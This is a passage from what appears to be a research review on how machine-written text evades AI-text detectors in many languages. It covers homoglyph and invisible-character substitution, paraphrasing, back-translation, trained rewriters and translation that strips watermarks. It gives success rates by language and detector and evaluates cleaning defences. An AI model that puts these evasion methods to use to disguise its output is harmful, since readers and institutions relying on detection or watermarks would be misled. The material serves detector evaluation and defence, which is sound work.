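The effect of invisible characters can reverse depending on the scoring model. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of the human texts containing these characters with one scoring model and 99.9% with another. The second model performed better on clean text.

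### Success rates in 11 languages

Macko and colleagues tested two character-level methods. One replaces letters with look-alikes from a large Unicode list. The other swaps a few Latin letters for Cyrillic ones and inserts invisible characters. The table shows how often each method made a detector miss machine text it had caught before the edit. "Working detectors" are those with an AUROC above 0.8 on unedited text in that language. The column for all 37 detectors also includes texts from the weaker generators.

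| Language | Look-alikes, working detectors | Look-alikes, all 37 detectors | Latin swaps and invisible characters, working detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 68% | 58% |
| Portuguese | 75% | 67% | 59% |
| Dutch | 74% | 70% | 56% |
| Catalan | 72% | 65% | 47% |
| Spanish | 70% | 63% | 54% |
| German | 64% | 63% | 45% |
| Russian | 54% | 55% | 47% |
| Czech | 46% | 49% | 23% |
| Ukrainian | 41% | 54% | 36% |
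| Arabic | 38% | 57% | 38% |
| Chinese | 11% | 25% | 19% |

The number of available look-alikes plausibly explains the order in the first column of results. Most Latin letters have look-alikes in Cyrillic, Greek or Unicode's mathematical alphabets. Cyrillic shares letters such as "а", "е" and "о" with Latin, but others, such as "ж" and "щ", have few convincing look-alikes. Arabic letters mostly resemble other forms of Arabic letters. Chinese has thousands of characters, most of which have no look-alike.

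This explanation is well supported for Chinese. The study's raters saw less damage in the edited Chinese texts than in those in any other language, which suggests that the program changed fewer characters. Chinese tokenization may also contribute. Replacing one Chinese character often affects little more than that character, while replacing one letter of "school" can break up the whole word.

The explanation is weaker for the alphabets. Czech uses Latin letters, yet its rate is lower than Russian's. Arabic's rate rises from 38% for working detectors to 57% for all detectors, slightly above Russian's. This is partly because the Arabic average for working detectors includes only fine-tuned ones, while homoglyphs do the most damage to statistical detectors.

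Results for a single detector also contradict a simple ranking by script. Against XLM-R trained on English, the look-alike method succeeded 95% of the time in Russian, 97% in Ukrainian and 92% in Czech, but only 38% in English. Chinese was again the lowest, at 16%. These rates aren't typical, because Macko and colleagues chose to examine this detector closely as the most easily fooled of the fine-tuned ones. But the results show that Cyrillic has enough look-alikes to defeat a detector that is vulnerable to them.

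When the researchers replaced far fewer letters, the attack's success rate against the same detector fell to between 5% and 23% in all 11 languages. An evader therefore has to choose between replacing few letters, which usually gets the text caught, and replacing many, which may make it look odd to a reader.

Invisible characters don't depend on look-alikes, so a lack of look-alikes in a script doesn't protect against them. Russian, Arabic and Chinese news articles contain few Latin letters for the mixed method to swap, so most of its success in those languages probably comes from the invisible characters. In Arabic, the mixed method worked as often as the look-alikes did, and raters saw no damage in the ten texts they checked.

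### Seven languages with the same alphabet

The seven Central European languages in Macko and Kopal's benchmark share an alphabet, so a change of script can't explain the differences between their results. Macko and Kopal used the look-alike method from the 2024 study. The four fine-tuned detectors in the table were trained on unedited German, Hungarian and Polish texts. The figures are AUROC scores.

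| Detector | Unedited, all seven | Edited, all seven | Edited, Czech | Edited, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| mDeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Binoculars | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

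The detector matters much more than the language here. The four fine-tuned detectors perform almost equally well on unedited text, but after the attack XLM-R performs close to chance, while Llama has lost only 0.04. Llama and Gemma are about ten times the size of the other two, and Macko and Kopal conclude that larger detectors resist obfuscation better. But the models also differ in design, tokenizer and pretraining data, any of which could have contributed to the difference.

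Czech held up better than German with every detector in the table, even though German was one of the training languages and Czech wasn't. This matches the low Czech rate in the 2024 study. Czech's many accented letters may explain this, since they may have fewer look-alikes than plain ones, but Slovak also has many accented letters, and XLM-R's AUROC on edited Slovak was only 0.48.

One ready-made detector, Longformer, scored 0.56 on unedited text and 0.62 under attack. The first score is close to chance, so the improvement is little evidence of robustness.

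### What an AUROC far below 0.5 means

Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC of 0.08 means that, in 100 random pairs of an edited machine text and a human text, the detector would rate the human text as more machine-like in about 92. (This assumes that the human texts were unedited, as they were in the 2024 study.)

An experiment by Wolff and Wolff helps explain the reversal. At each position in a text, they had a small language model rank all possible next tokens from most to least likely, then recorded the rank of the actual token. The average rank was 14 for machine text, 128 for human text and 371 for machine text with homoglyphs. The text with homoglyphs was less predictable than human writing, so a detector that treats unpredictability as a sign of a human author scored it as the most human of the three.

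Wolff and Wolff conclude that detectors learn what is typical of machine text and classify everything else as human. A word that mixes letters from two alphabets is typical of neither machine nor human text, so detectors classify it as human.

Reversing the detector's verdicts wouldn't solve the problem. A reversed Fast-DetectGPT would have an AUROC of 0.92 on the edited texts but only 0.20 on unedited ones, and the user doesn't know which texts are edited.

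### Kazakh and its two alphabets

In English, a Cyrillic letter in the middle of a word is good evidence of tampering. Macko and colleagues suggest detecting texts that mix scripts as a simple defense. In Kazakh, this would flag human writing, because ordinary writers mix Latin letters into Cyrillic words. Ozaman found such letters in 5.2% of the human passages in the benchmark, most often a Latin "i" in place of the identical-looking Kazakh letter. A likely cause is that the Russian keyboard layout lacks the Kazakh letter. Only 1.7% of the machine outputs had Latin look-alikes, so a rule that flags every mixed word would flag human passages at about three times the rate of machine outputs.

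Deliberate homoglyphs still work in Kazakh. In 409 machine passages, Ozaman replaced a tenth of the eligible Cyrillic letters with Latin lookalikes. The table shows the share of machine passages each detector caught at its calibrated threshold in this test and in the test on text converted to Kazakhstan's 2021 Latin alphabet.

| Detector | Cyrillic, unedited | Cyrillic with Latin look-alikes | Latin alphabet |
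|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | 99.3% | 27.1% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars with Gemma | 49.1% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with mGPT trained on Kazakh | 9.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

No calibrated threshold worked after the change of alphabet. Of the 20 detectors that Ozaman ran on the Latin-script text, 17 caught at most 0.5% of the machine-written passages. The other three caught more, but they also flagged 15% to 85% of the human-written passages in the new alphabet.

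Changing alphabets isn't necessarily an attack, since a student may have good reasons to do it and, unlike a homoglyph, the change is obvious to any reader. But a detector calibrated on Cyrillic would either miss nearly all machine text in the new alphabet or wrongly flag the work of many honest writers, depending on which detector the school chose.

Before running the detector, Ozaman addressed both problems by converting Latin-alphabet text back to Cyrillic and replacing Latin look-alikes inside Cyrillic words with the Cyrillic letters they imitate. Without retraining, mDeBERTa then caught 99.0% of the machine text in both tests and flagged only 0.4% of human text converted the same way. Binoculars' AUROC on the Latin-alphabet text rose from 0.35 to 0.92.

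The result for the Latin alphabet is probably optimistic. A program produced the Latin text using fixed rules, and Ozaman's converter reversed those rules, restoring 96.1% of the words exactly. The study didn't test the informal spellings that people often use when typing Kazakh in Latin letters, or the other versions of the alphabet that Kazakhstan published in 2017 and 2018.

### Cleaning the characters before detection

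Normalization converts characters to a standard form. *Data interference* (2025), a study of errors in text collections, describes Unicode's own normalization procedures. These unify different encodings of essentially the same character, such as an "é" stored as one character or as an "e" plus an accent. They do not convert the Cyrillic "а" to the Latin "a", because the two are different letters.

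Standard normalization therefore does nothing against most homoglyphs. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a homoglyph attack succeeded 41% of the time with or without normalization. Adding a table that replaces common look-alikes with the Latin letters they imitate cut the success rate to 2%. The restored texts were easy to catch, though, because the detector flagged text unusually readily. At its default threshold, it also labelled 76% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine text.

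Shill and Nandi provide stronger evidence because they kept thresholds that flagged 1% of clean human text. Their program deleted invisible characters, replaced look-alike characters using a table of 47 pairs, and applied standard normalization. It exactly restored 97% of the texts with invisible characters, and all nine detectors again performed as they had on clean text. The log-likelihood detector's false positive rate on human texts with invisible characters fell from 98% to 1%.

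The program exactly restored only 31% of the texts altered with homoglyphs, but its near-complete repairs were enough for the detectors to catch 86% to 104% as much machine text as they had before the attack.

Unicode's full list of look-alikes worked worse than the short table. It removed 98% of the substituted characters, compared with 62% for the short table, but detection didn't recover, and four of the nine detectors flagged more clean human text than before. The full list also pairs some ordinary characters with each other, such as the digit 1 and the letter "l", so a program that applies it to the whole text will change normal writing too.

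Cleaning can't reverse edits that use ordinary letters, such as synonym swaps or misspellings. In another English collection, where the homoglyph attack also replaced words, the detectors recovered between 16% and 91% of their original detection rates after cleaning.

### Where cleaning is harder

The results above come from English and Kazakh. Other languages use accents, marks and invisible characters that a text-cleaning program designed for English may remove as unnecessary.

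The direction of the replacement has to suit the language. A program for English turns the Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a". The same program, run on Russian essays, would put Latin letters into nearly every word, which is what the attack does. Ozaman's program works in the opposite direction because the texts are in Cyrillic. Serbian uses both alphabets, so a program would have to choose an alphabet for each text or even each word. The Russian word "сор" ("litter") looks just like the English "cop", and only the surrounding words show which alphabet the writer meant. Scientific writing has a similar problem in any language because its Greek symbols are usually genuine, as Creo and Pudasaini point out.

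Removing accents can also damage text. The cleaning program in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) separates letters from their accents and other marks, then deletes the marks. This has little effect on English. In Spanish, "papá" ("dad") would become "papa" ("potato"). Unicode treats the Russian "й" as "и" plus a mark, so "мой" ("my") would become "мои", the plural form. In Hindi, most vowels after a consonant are marks attached to it, so a program that deleted every such mark would leave mainly consonants.

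The same program deletes all invisible formatting characters. Persian spelling uses one of them inside many words to stop two letters from joining, so removing it produces a visible misspelling. Several Indian scripts use similar characters to control how letters combine.

Arabic has optional marks for short vowels. Most writers leave them out, but some include them, for example in religious texts or children's books. If a cleaning program keeps these marks, an evader can add or remove them to change the tokens without changing the words. If the program deletes them, it also changes the text of honest writers who used them.

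Damage from cleaning may not matter much if the detector still separates human from machine text afterwards. The user can check this by cleaning texts known to be human-written with the same program and measuring the false positive rate, as Ozaman did for Kazakh. Cleaning the training texts as well isn't always a good idea. *DeBERTa-ConPara* found that it removed the edited examples the detector could have learned from, and that cleaning only the texts being checked gave better results.

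## How well do paraphrasing and translation hide machine text across languages?

Paraphrasing with a capable chat model does little to hide machine text from fine-tuned detectors, though it often lowers the scores of statistical ones. Programs trained to make machine text resemble human text weaken both kinds of detector far more, but at least one may do so by producing bad writing. Back-translation barely affects fine-tuned detectors, but translating a text into another language removes most of a watermark, a hidden signal in the choice of words.

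### Two benchmarks that seem to disagree

Wu and colleagues tested four ways of rewriting machine text in eight languages. On average, rewriting cut the F1 of their fine-tuned XLM-R from nearly 1 to 0.77 and that of mDeBERTa to 0.73. Character noise (repeated, missing, look-alike or invisible characters) left both at about 0.98. By these figures, rewriting is a much greater threat to fine-tuned detectors than character noise is.

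Macko and Kopal found the opposite in seven Central European languages. They had a recent general-purpose model paraphrase news articles and social media posts, 100 machine texts of each kind per language. Homoglyphs did serious damage to several fine-tuned detectors, while paraphrasing made the machine texts slightly easier for them to recognize. Each cell in this table gives the AUROC before and after paraphrasing:

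| Detector | All seven languages | German | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| mDeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.97 → 0.98 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, statistical | 0.80 → 0.71 | 0.81 → 0.79 | 0.82 → 0.53 |
| Binoculars, statistical | 0.78 → 0.71 | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.81 → 0.60 |
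| BLOOMZ-3B, ready-made | 0.68 → 0.85 | 0.67 → 0.84 | 0.69 → 0.83 |

The pattern is the same at a fixed threshold. At a 5% false positive rate, mDeBERTa detected 85% of machine texts before paraphrasing and 91% after. Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 44% to 25%, and from 48.5% to 13% in Hungarian.

### It depends on who does the rewriting

Most of the conflict comes from the averages of Wu and colleagues, which combine very different kinds of rewriting. Here are their two-label F1 scores, averaged over all eight languages:

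| Edit to the machine text | XLM-R | mDeBERTa | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Revision by a chat model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Back-translation | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Word replacement by a language model | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Large trained rewriter | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Small trained rewriter | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Character noise (four kinds) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.46 |

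The second row comes from a separate test, excluded from the paraphrasing average, in which a commercial chat model polished, expanded or condensed the machine texts. "Polishing" meant rewriting a text in the model's own style at the same length, which is effectively paraphrasing. The fine-tuned detectors lost no measurable performance, and Binoculars lost a little. This agrees with Macko and Kopal's results, and with the 2024 study in which a chat model's paraphrases rarely evaded detection in any language.

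The simplest explanation is that a chat model's paraphrase is also machine text, and fine-tuned detectors seem to detect features that many models share. The detectors may instead have learned the style of the chat model that revised the texts, since it had also written a quarter of the benchmark's machine texts. But Macko and Kopal's paraphraser wasn't one of their eight generators, and their detectors still detected its output.

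Statistical detectors are more vulnerable because they depend on a single scoring model. Macko and Kopal used mGPT, which is fairly old and may assign low probability to phrasing in a newer model's paraphrase, even when that phrasing is typical of machine text. They didn't test this explanation.

Wu and colleagues trained the two rewriters on pairs of machine and human texts, so the training rewarded moving away from the style of a language model. The small rewriter was very effective at hiding machine text. If mDeBERTa flagged almost no human texts, an F1 of 0.41 means that it caught only about 7% of the texts this model rewrote. It caught about half of the large rewriter's texts.

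The small rewriter probably did not produce text that people would want to use, though. If it had learned to write like a person, the machine texts' average log-likelihood should have moved from −1.83 towards the human average of −2.24 (from a perplexity of about 6 to about 9). Instead, the average fell to −4.20, a perplexity of about 67, which is closer to machine text with look-alike characters (−5.71) than to human writing.

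Wu and colleagues describe this as imitating the less predictable style of human text, but the rewritten texts were far less predictable than human text. Clumsy or garbled sentences would also make text less predictable. Wu and colleagues don't report checking whether the rewritten texts stayed readable and kept their meaning, so the 7% figure can't show how well a good paraphrase would hide machine text.

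### Differences in training and measurement

The two studies also trained their detectors on different kinds of machine text. Half of Macko and Kopal's training texts were social media posts, and language models had produced the machine-written ones by paraphrasing human posts several times. Their detectors therefore learned to classify paraphrases as machine text. Wu and colleagues had each model summarize a human text in one sentence and then write a new text from the summary, so their unedited machine texts weren't paraphrases in the same sense.

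Longer texts may also explain some of the improvement in Macko and Kopal's detectors after paraphrasing. The paraphrased texts were on average about twice as long as the originals, although the spread was so wide that a few extreme cases may account for much of the increase. One generator's posts averaged only seven words, which gives a detector very little text to analyze. In Wu and colleagues' three-label task, mDeBERTa's F1 rose from 0.66 on texts of about 64 tokens to 0.97 on texts of about 512.

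Wu and colleagues don't say in the paper or its appendices whether they trained their detectors on edited texts. The training portion of the dataset contains all eight kinds of edit, but the name of the test, "cross-paraphrase", suggests that the detectors hadn't seen them, since the similarly named "cross-language" test uses languages absent from training.

The results for character noise suggest the opposite. Wu and colleagues' XLM-R had an F1 of 0.99 on texts with look-alike characters, while the same kind of attack reduced Macko and Kopal's XLM-R almost to guessing. Macko and Kopal's attack probably altered more of the words, which could explain part of the gap. But Wu and colleagues added noise only to machine texts, so a detector trained on them could score almost perfectly by treating any noise as a sign of machine writing. It would then wrongly flag human texts that contain typing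 errors.

The three-label results are also hard to reconcile with the two-label ones. These are mDeBERTa's F1 scores in both tasks:

| Edit to the machine text | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Word replacement by a language model | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Small trained rewriter | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Large trained rewriter | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Back-translation | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Revision by a chat model | 1.00 | 0.83 |

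The small rewriter nearly defeats the two-label detector but has little effect on the three-label one, although the three-label task is otherwise harder. The two detectors appear from the paper's description to differ only in the third label and the extra training texts that go with it. If so, a training change unrelated to the attack was enough to undo most of its effect, and a rewriter's success rate against one fine-tuned detector may not hold against another.

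The last row has a more natural explanation. With three labels, the detector has to tell machine texts from human texts after the same chat model has revised both. Revision makes it harder to tell who wrote the first draft, but it doesn't hide that a machine was involved.

Some of the loss in F1 may also come from the threshold, as it did for XLM-R on texts with replaced Hindi words. Wu and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show how much a better threshold could recover. The threshold can't explain why Macko and Kopal's detectors improved, because those detectors also improved at a fixed false positive rate.

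The kind of rewriter is the best-supported explanation for the conflict, since results within a single benchmark point to it. Training data, text length and measurement may also contribute, but no experiment has varied them one at a time. Running Macko and Kopal's paraphraser on Wu and colleagues' texts, and the two trained rewriters on Macko and Kopal's texts, would be a fairly easy way to find out more.

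### Which languages are hardest?

The hardest language depends on the rewriter. These are mDeBERTa's two-label F1 scores for the four kinds of rewriting:

| Language | Word replacement | Small trained rewriter | Large trained rewriter | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| German | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| French | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
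| Portuguese | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Russian | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Arabic | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Chinese | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The detector does not generally do better on English. In every column, it scores at least as well on Arabic, which is unrelated to English and uses a different script. The two clear outliers are word replacement in Chinese and the large trained rewriter in Russian.

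The Chinese result seems to be an artifact of the editing program. After word replacement, mDeBERTa gave nearly every text the same label, yet a simple log-likelihood detector scored 0.89 on the edited Chinese texts. It had scored at most 0.58 on unedited Chinese when Wu and colleagues chose its threshold on a single language. Swapping in less expected words alone should have made the texts harder for this detector to classify. The program probably left some regular trace in Chinese, perhaps in the spacing, that made the texts look more predictable. Judged by mDeBERTa alone, word replacement would appear to work unusually well in Chinese.

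In Russian, the large rewriter brought mDeBERTa down to 0.49 and XLM-R to 0.50, but Binoculars scored 0.73 on the same texts, above its average of 0.69 across languages. The rewriter may have been unusually good at Russian, or made errors that the fine-tuned detectors didn't associate with machines. Russian readers could quickly tell which explanation is right.

Hungarian is the outlier in Macko and Kopal's results, but only for statistical detectors. Before paraphrasing, Fast-DetectGPT did slightly better on Hungarian than on the average language, so its scoring model wasn't simply bad at Hungarian. Hungarian is the only one of the seven languages outside the Indo-European family, and it builds long words from many endings. The paraphraser may have produced awkward Hungarian, or good Hungarian with word forms that were rare in the scoring model's training data.

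A shortage of Hungarian text is a less convincing explanation, because Fast-DetectGPT lost only 7 points in Slovenian, which has far fewer speakers, compared with 29 in Hungarian. Macko and Kopal don't discuss the cause. Their automatic check flagged about 18% of all paraphrased texts as having changed language, but it also flagged 15% of texts with homoglyphs, which can't change the language. Most of these flags were probably errors, especially on short posts.

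### Back-translation and the quality of the translator

Wu and colleagues call back-translation the mildest of their eight edits, based on an average over four detectors. Their detailed results support this for XLM-R and mDeBERTa, which still caught about 95% of the back-translated texts. They don't support it in general. Over the same four detectors, the large trained rewriter left a higher average F1 (0.63, against 0.58), and most statistical detectors coped with it better than with back-translation. (The detailed table also prints identical back-translation scores for two pairs of different detectors, so some of its entries must be wrong.)

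The effect of back-translation on statistical detectors varied a lot by language. The F1 of Binoculars fell from 0.75 to 0.49 in Spanish and from 0.81 to 0.58 in Portuguese, but only from 0.65 to 0.61 in English and from 0.69 to 0.65 in Chinese. English texts were translated into Chinese and back, and all other texts into English and back, so the two languages with the smallest losses used the same language pair. The shared pair might have contributed to the smaller losses, or Binoculars might have lost less because it was weaker on English and Chinese to begin with.

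Translation quality should matter because back-translation involves two translations, and errors from both accumulate. If a program translates 95% of sentences correctly in each direction and its errors are independent, about 90% of sentences are correct after both translations. At 70% in each direction, only 49% are. A method that does little damage to a Spanish text could therefore ruin a text in a language with poor translation software.

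Translation errors also affect detection. A good translation system produces fluent, predictable sentences, which a detector can still recognize as machine text. Odd word choices and grammatical mistakes from a poor system raise the text's perplexity, which makes it look more human to a statistical detector. Back-translation could therefore appear to evade detection best in the languages where it damages the text most. A fine-tuned detector might instead treat these mistakes as signs of machine text, if its training data included machine text with similar ones.

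Some evidence suggests that errors affected the results of Wu and colleagues. GECScore, their detector based on grammar correction, did very badly on machine texts with deliberate misspellings (F1 of 0.31), so it evidently classifies texts that need many corrections as human. It did about as badly on back-translated texts (0.29), but its F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.91 on texts that a chat model had revised. The translation program seems to have introduced mistakes or awkward phrasing, while the chat model seems to have removed such flaws.

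Wu and colleagues used a dedicated translation model that is much weaker than current chat models. A better translator would probably make the text more readable but protect it less against statistical detectors. Researchers could test this directly by running the same texts through a weak and a strong translator in one language, then asking native readers to judge both versions.

Translation also has uses other than evasion. Some detectors back-translate a text to measure how much it changes, and some users translate texts into English before checking them, which can make human writing look machine-written.

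### Watermarks

The maker of a language model can watermark its text by building a slight statistical bias into the model's choice of words. A program that knows the rule can then test for that bias without having to learn what machine text looks like. *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measures how translation affects three such watermarks.

The simplest of the three works token by token. Before the model picks a token, the watermarking program uses the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then raises the scores of the green tokens a little, so the model picks them more often than chance would predict. A reader can't see the difference. The detector recreates the lists for each position, counts the green tokens and calculates

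s = (G − γL) / √(Lγ(1 − γ)).

L is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A text without the watermark should have about γL green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation around that number. The detector reports a watermark if s is above a threshold.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green at each position. Without a watermark, about 100 tokens would be green, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If 140 are green, s is 5.7, which would almost never happen by chance.

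Translation replaces the tokens that carry this signal. "School" may have been green in the English text, but the French word "école" is a different token that the program never favored. The preceding tokens also change, so the detector recreates different lists. Each French token is then about as likely to be red as green. If 104 of 200 tokens were green, s would be only 0.6, which is ordinary for human writing.

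He et al. generated watermarked answers to 500 English prompts with two small language models and had a chat model translate them into Chinese, Japanese, French and German. Watermark strength after translation differed from the original by an average of 84% to 98%, depending on the model and watermark. A complete loss would give 100%. Strength before translation was only weakly correlated with strength afterwards, with average correlations between 0.05 and 0.28.

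The watermarks survived no better in French and German, which are closer to English, than in Chinese and Japanese. With one of the models, the simple watermark changed by 87% in Chinese and 98% in French. This makes sense because the watermarks rely on token lists, and similar grammar doesn't help if the tokens are different.

Another watermark bases the lists on the meaning of the preceding text instead of its exact tokens. It held up best overall, but its strength still changed by 84% with one model and 90% with the other. Even if the French context produces the same lists as the English one, "école" and "school" can be on different lists.

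He and colleagues designed a watermark to fix both problems. It groups words that have the same meaning in different languages and gives each group one color, so "school" and "école" are both green or both red. It also aims to produce similar lists for contexts with similar meanings, whatever the language. They report that this makes the watermark substantially easier to detect after translation, though the method has limitations.

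Grouping words by meaning is probably harder in languages whose words tokenizers split into many pieces. A fragment such as "теп", from the Kazakh "мектепке" ("to school"), has no English counterpart that could be given the same color. Translators also merge words, split them and choose among synonyms, so even a good dictionary of word groups would preserve only part of the signal.

Translation weakens a watermark just as much when it is done for foreign readers as when it is done to hide the watermark. A Kazakh essay without a watermark could therefore be a translation of watermarked English text, so the missing watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote the essay, even if every model that can write Kazakh watermarks its output.

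## Is a detector easier to fool in a language it was not trained on?

Detectors trained only on English are easier to fool in other languages, but this may just be because they are less accurate in those languages to begin with. When Macko and colleagues obfuscated machine texts in 2024, English-trained detectors lost 3.9% of their AUROC on English and an average of 15.8% on ten other languages. Detectors trained on Spanish or Russian lost a lot on English but little on most other unseen languages. Two benchmarks from 2026 measured obfuscation in several languages, but neither tested edited text in a language missing from the detector's training data.

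### Adding up or compounding

A detector can be weaker in an unseen language and weaker against edited text without either weakness making the other worse. Suppose it catches 90% of unedited machine texts in its training language and 70% after an edit, a drop of 20 points. In an unseen language, it catches 80% of unedited texts. If it catches 60% there after the same edit, the drop is again 20 points, and the two weaknesses add up. If it catches only 40%, the drop is 40 points, twice as large, and the weaknesses compound.

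Telling these cases apart requires testing the detector on both unedited and edited text, in both a training language and an unseen one. Wu and colleagues ran three of these four tests. Their mDeBERTa had an F1 of 1.00 on unedited text in its training languages, 0.98 on unedited text in unseen languages, and an average of 0.73 on rewritten text in its training languages. If the losses added up, it would score about 0.71 on rewritten text in an unseen language, but the benchmark doesn't include that test. La Cava and Tagarelli also tested attacks and languages separately.

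### Results by training language

Macko and colleagues made all four measurements. The table shows how much of their AUROC the fine-tuned detectors lost, averaged over the eight editing methods that passed the human check, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. The last column is the average for the eight languages that no detector was trained on.

| Trained on | English texts | Spanish texts | Russian texts | Eight other languages |
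|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.9% (±3.0) | 19.2% (±7.6) | 16.6% (±7.8) | 15.2% |
| Spanish | 21.5% (±10.1) | 5.2% (±3.6) | 11.2% (±6.0) | 6.7% |
| Russian | 17.1% (±9.4) | 6.7% (±4.9) | 2.8% (±1.5) | 6.4% |
| All three | 2.1% (±1.8) | 4.7% (±2.7) | 4.4% (±2.2) | 6.5% |

Outside English, the English-trained detectors lost between 7% (Chinese) and 24% (Dutch). Detectors trained on English, Spanish and Russian together lost 5.8% on average across all 11 test languages.

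Detectors trained on Spanish or Russian lost the most performance on English, which they had not been trained on. This is weak evidence by itself, because the attacks were also strongest in English. The synonym dictionary, for example, had little effect in any other language.

Comparing detectors on the same texts avoids this problem because every detector in a column of the table faced the same edits. On English texts, the English-trained detectors lost 3.9% while the other two groups lost 17% and 22%, so strong attacks can't be the whole explanation. On Spanish and Russian texts too, detectors trained only on the language of the test lost the least among those trained on a single language. Across the three columns, they lost 4% on average, compared with 15% for detectors trained on one of the other two languages.

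However, the last column shows that a detector is not necessarily easier to fool in a language it was not trained on. Spanish-trained detectors lost 6.7% on the eight languages that no detector was trained on, not much more than the 5.2% they lost on Spanish. Only the English-trained detectors did badly on these eight. Training on all three languages didn't reduce the loss there either, and the better overall average of those detectors comes mostly from their results on English.

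### How certain are these differences?

The intervals are wide, mainly because a few edits had most of the effect. For the English-trained detectors, the interval on English runs from 0.9% to 6.9%, which overlaps with their intervals on Arabic, Chinese, Czech and German. The comparison between detectors on English texts is more secure, because the intervals for the Spanish- and Russian-trained detectors start at 11.5% and 7.7%, above the English-trained detectors' upper limit. On Spanish texts, however, the results are too uncertain to show whether the Spanish-trained or the Russian-trained detectors are more robust. Macko and colleagues also found no significant difference in robustness between detectors trained on all three languages and those trained on Spanish or Russian alone.

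Each training group contains only five detectors, all tested with the same eight editing methods. The intervals may therefore understate how much other detectors would vary.

The two homoglyph methods caused about three quarters of the total AUROC loss among fine-tuned detectors, while paraphrasing by a chat model caused almost none. The study therefore gives little evidence on whether paraphrasing fools a detector more easily in a language it was not trained on.

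### Less accurate detectors have less margin

The biggest problem with these comparisons is that the detectors weren't equally accurate before the attack. On unedited English texts from the three strongest generators, the English-trained detectors had an average AUROC of 0.997, the Spanish-trained ones 0.86 and the Russian-trained ones 0.81. On the eight languages that none of the detectors were trained on, the English-trained detectors averaged 0.79 and the other groups 0.89 to 0.93.

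An edit that lowers every machine text's score by the same amount does little harm to a nearly perfect detector and a lot of harm to a mediocre one. If human and machine scores both follow a bell curve with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where d is the distance between the average human and average machine score, measured in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. The table starts from the real AUROCs on English and applies a hypothetical edit that lowers machine scores by one standard deviation:

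| | English-trained | Spanish-trained |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on unedited English | 0.997 | 0.86 |
| Distance between average scores | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Distance after the edit | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| AUROC after the edit | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| AUROC lost | 1.8% | 25% |

The edit moves both detectors' scores equally far, yet one loses about 14 times as much of its AUROC as the other. The published figures of 3.9% and 21.5% differ by a factor of only about 5.5. The published results could therefore occur even if edits affect scores no more in an unseen language than in a familiar one.

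This makes no difference to someone who relies on the detector, because the edited texts get through either way, but it matters for explaining why they get through. If the small margin is the cause, making a detector more accurate on unedited Dutch should also make it harder to fool in Dutch, without any special protection against attacks.

A detector can also be too weak for an attack to show much effect. The seven ready-made detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.73 on English before the attack and lost 20% of it. On Chinese, they averaged 0.56 and lost less than 1%. They lost less on Chinese because they hardly worked there before the attack, not because they were more robust.

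The English-trained XLM-R gives more direct evidence because it was accurate on unedited text in both languages being compared, with an AUROC of 0.998 on English and 0.976 on Catalan. The look-alike method was about equally strong in the two languages on average, with success rates against working detectors of 77% in English and 72% in Catalan, and raters saw about the same amount of damage in both. Against XLM-R, however, it succeeded 38% of the time in English and 91% in Catalan. Most other languages the detector was not trained on showed the same pattern, but Chinese did not.

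This looks like compounding, but it isn't conclusive. The detector was the most easily fooled of the fine-tuned ones, so its results are probably extreme. The small difference in AUROC could also hide a large difference in margin. If the scores follow a bell curve, the averages for human and AI text were 4.1 standard deviations apart in English and 2.8 in Catalan.

### When the training data covers every language

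Training a detector on a language doesn't protect it from attacks in that language. Wu and colleagues tested attacks in eight languages and found a similarly low average F1 in each (0.41 to 0.47). F1 depended more on the type of attack than on the language.

These averages are weak evidence about fine-tuned detectors, since three of the four detectors were statistical. They are also so low that they leave little room for differences between languages.

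The average results were similar across the eight languages, but the standard deviation across types of attack was about 24 points in Chinese and Arabic, compared with 20 in the Indo-European languages. A person choosing an attack at random would do about equally well in any of the languages, but one who knows which attack works best might gain more in Chinese or Arabic. Wu and colleagues attribute the larger variation to linguistic complexity. Editing programs of uneven quality could also explain it, particularly in Chinese, where one word-replacement program apparently left traces that a simple detector could recognize.

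### Hindi, Telugu and Tamil

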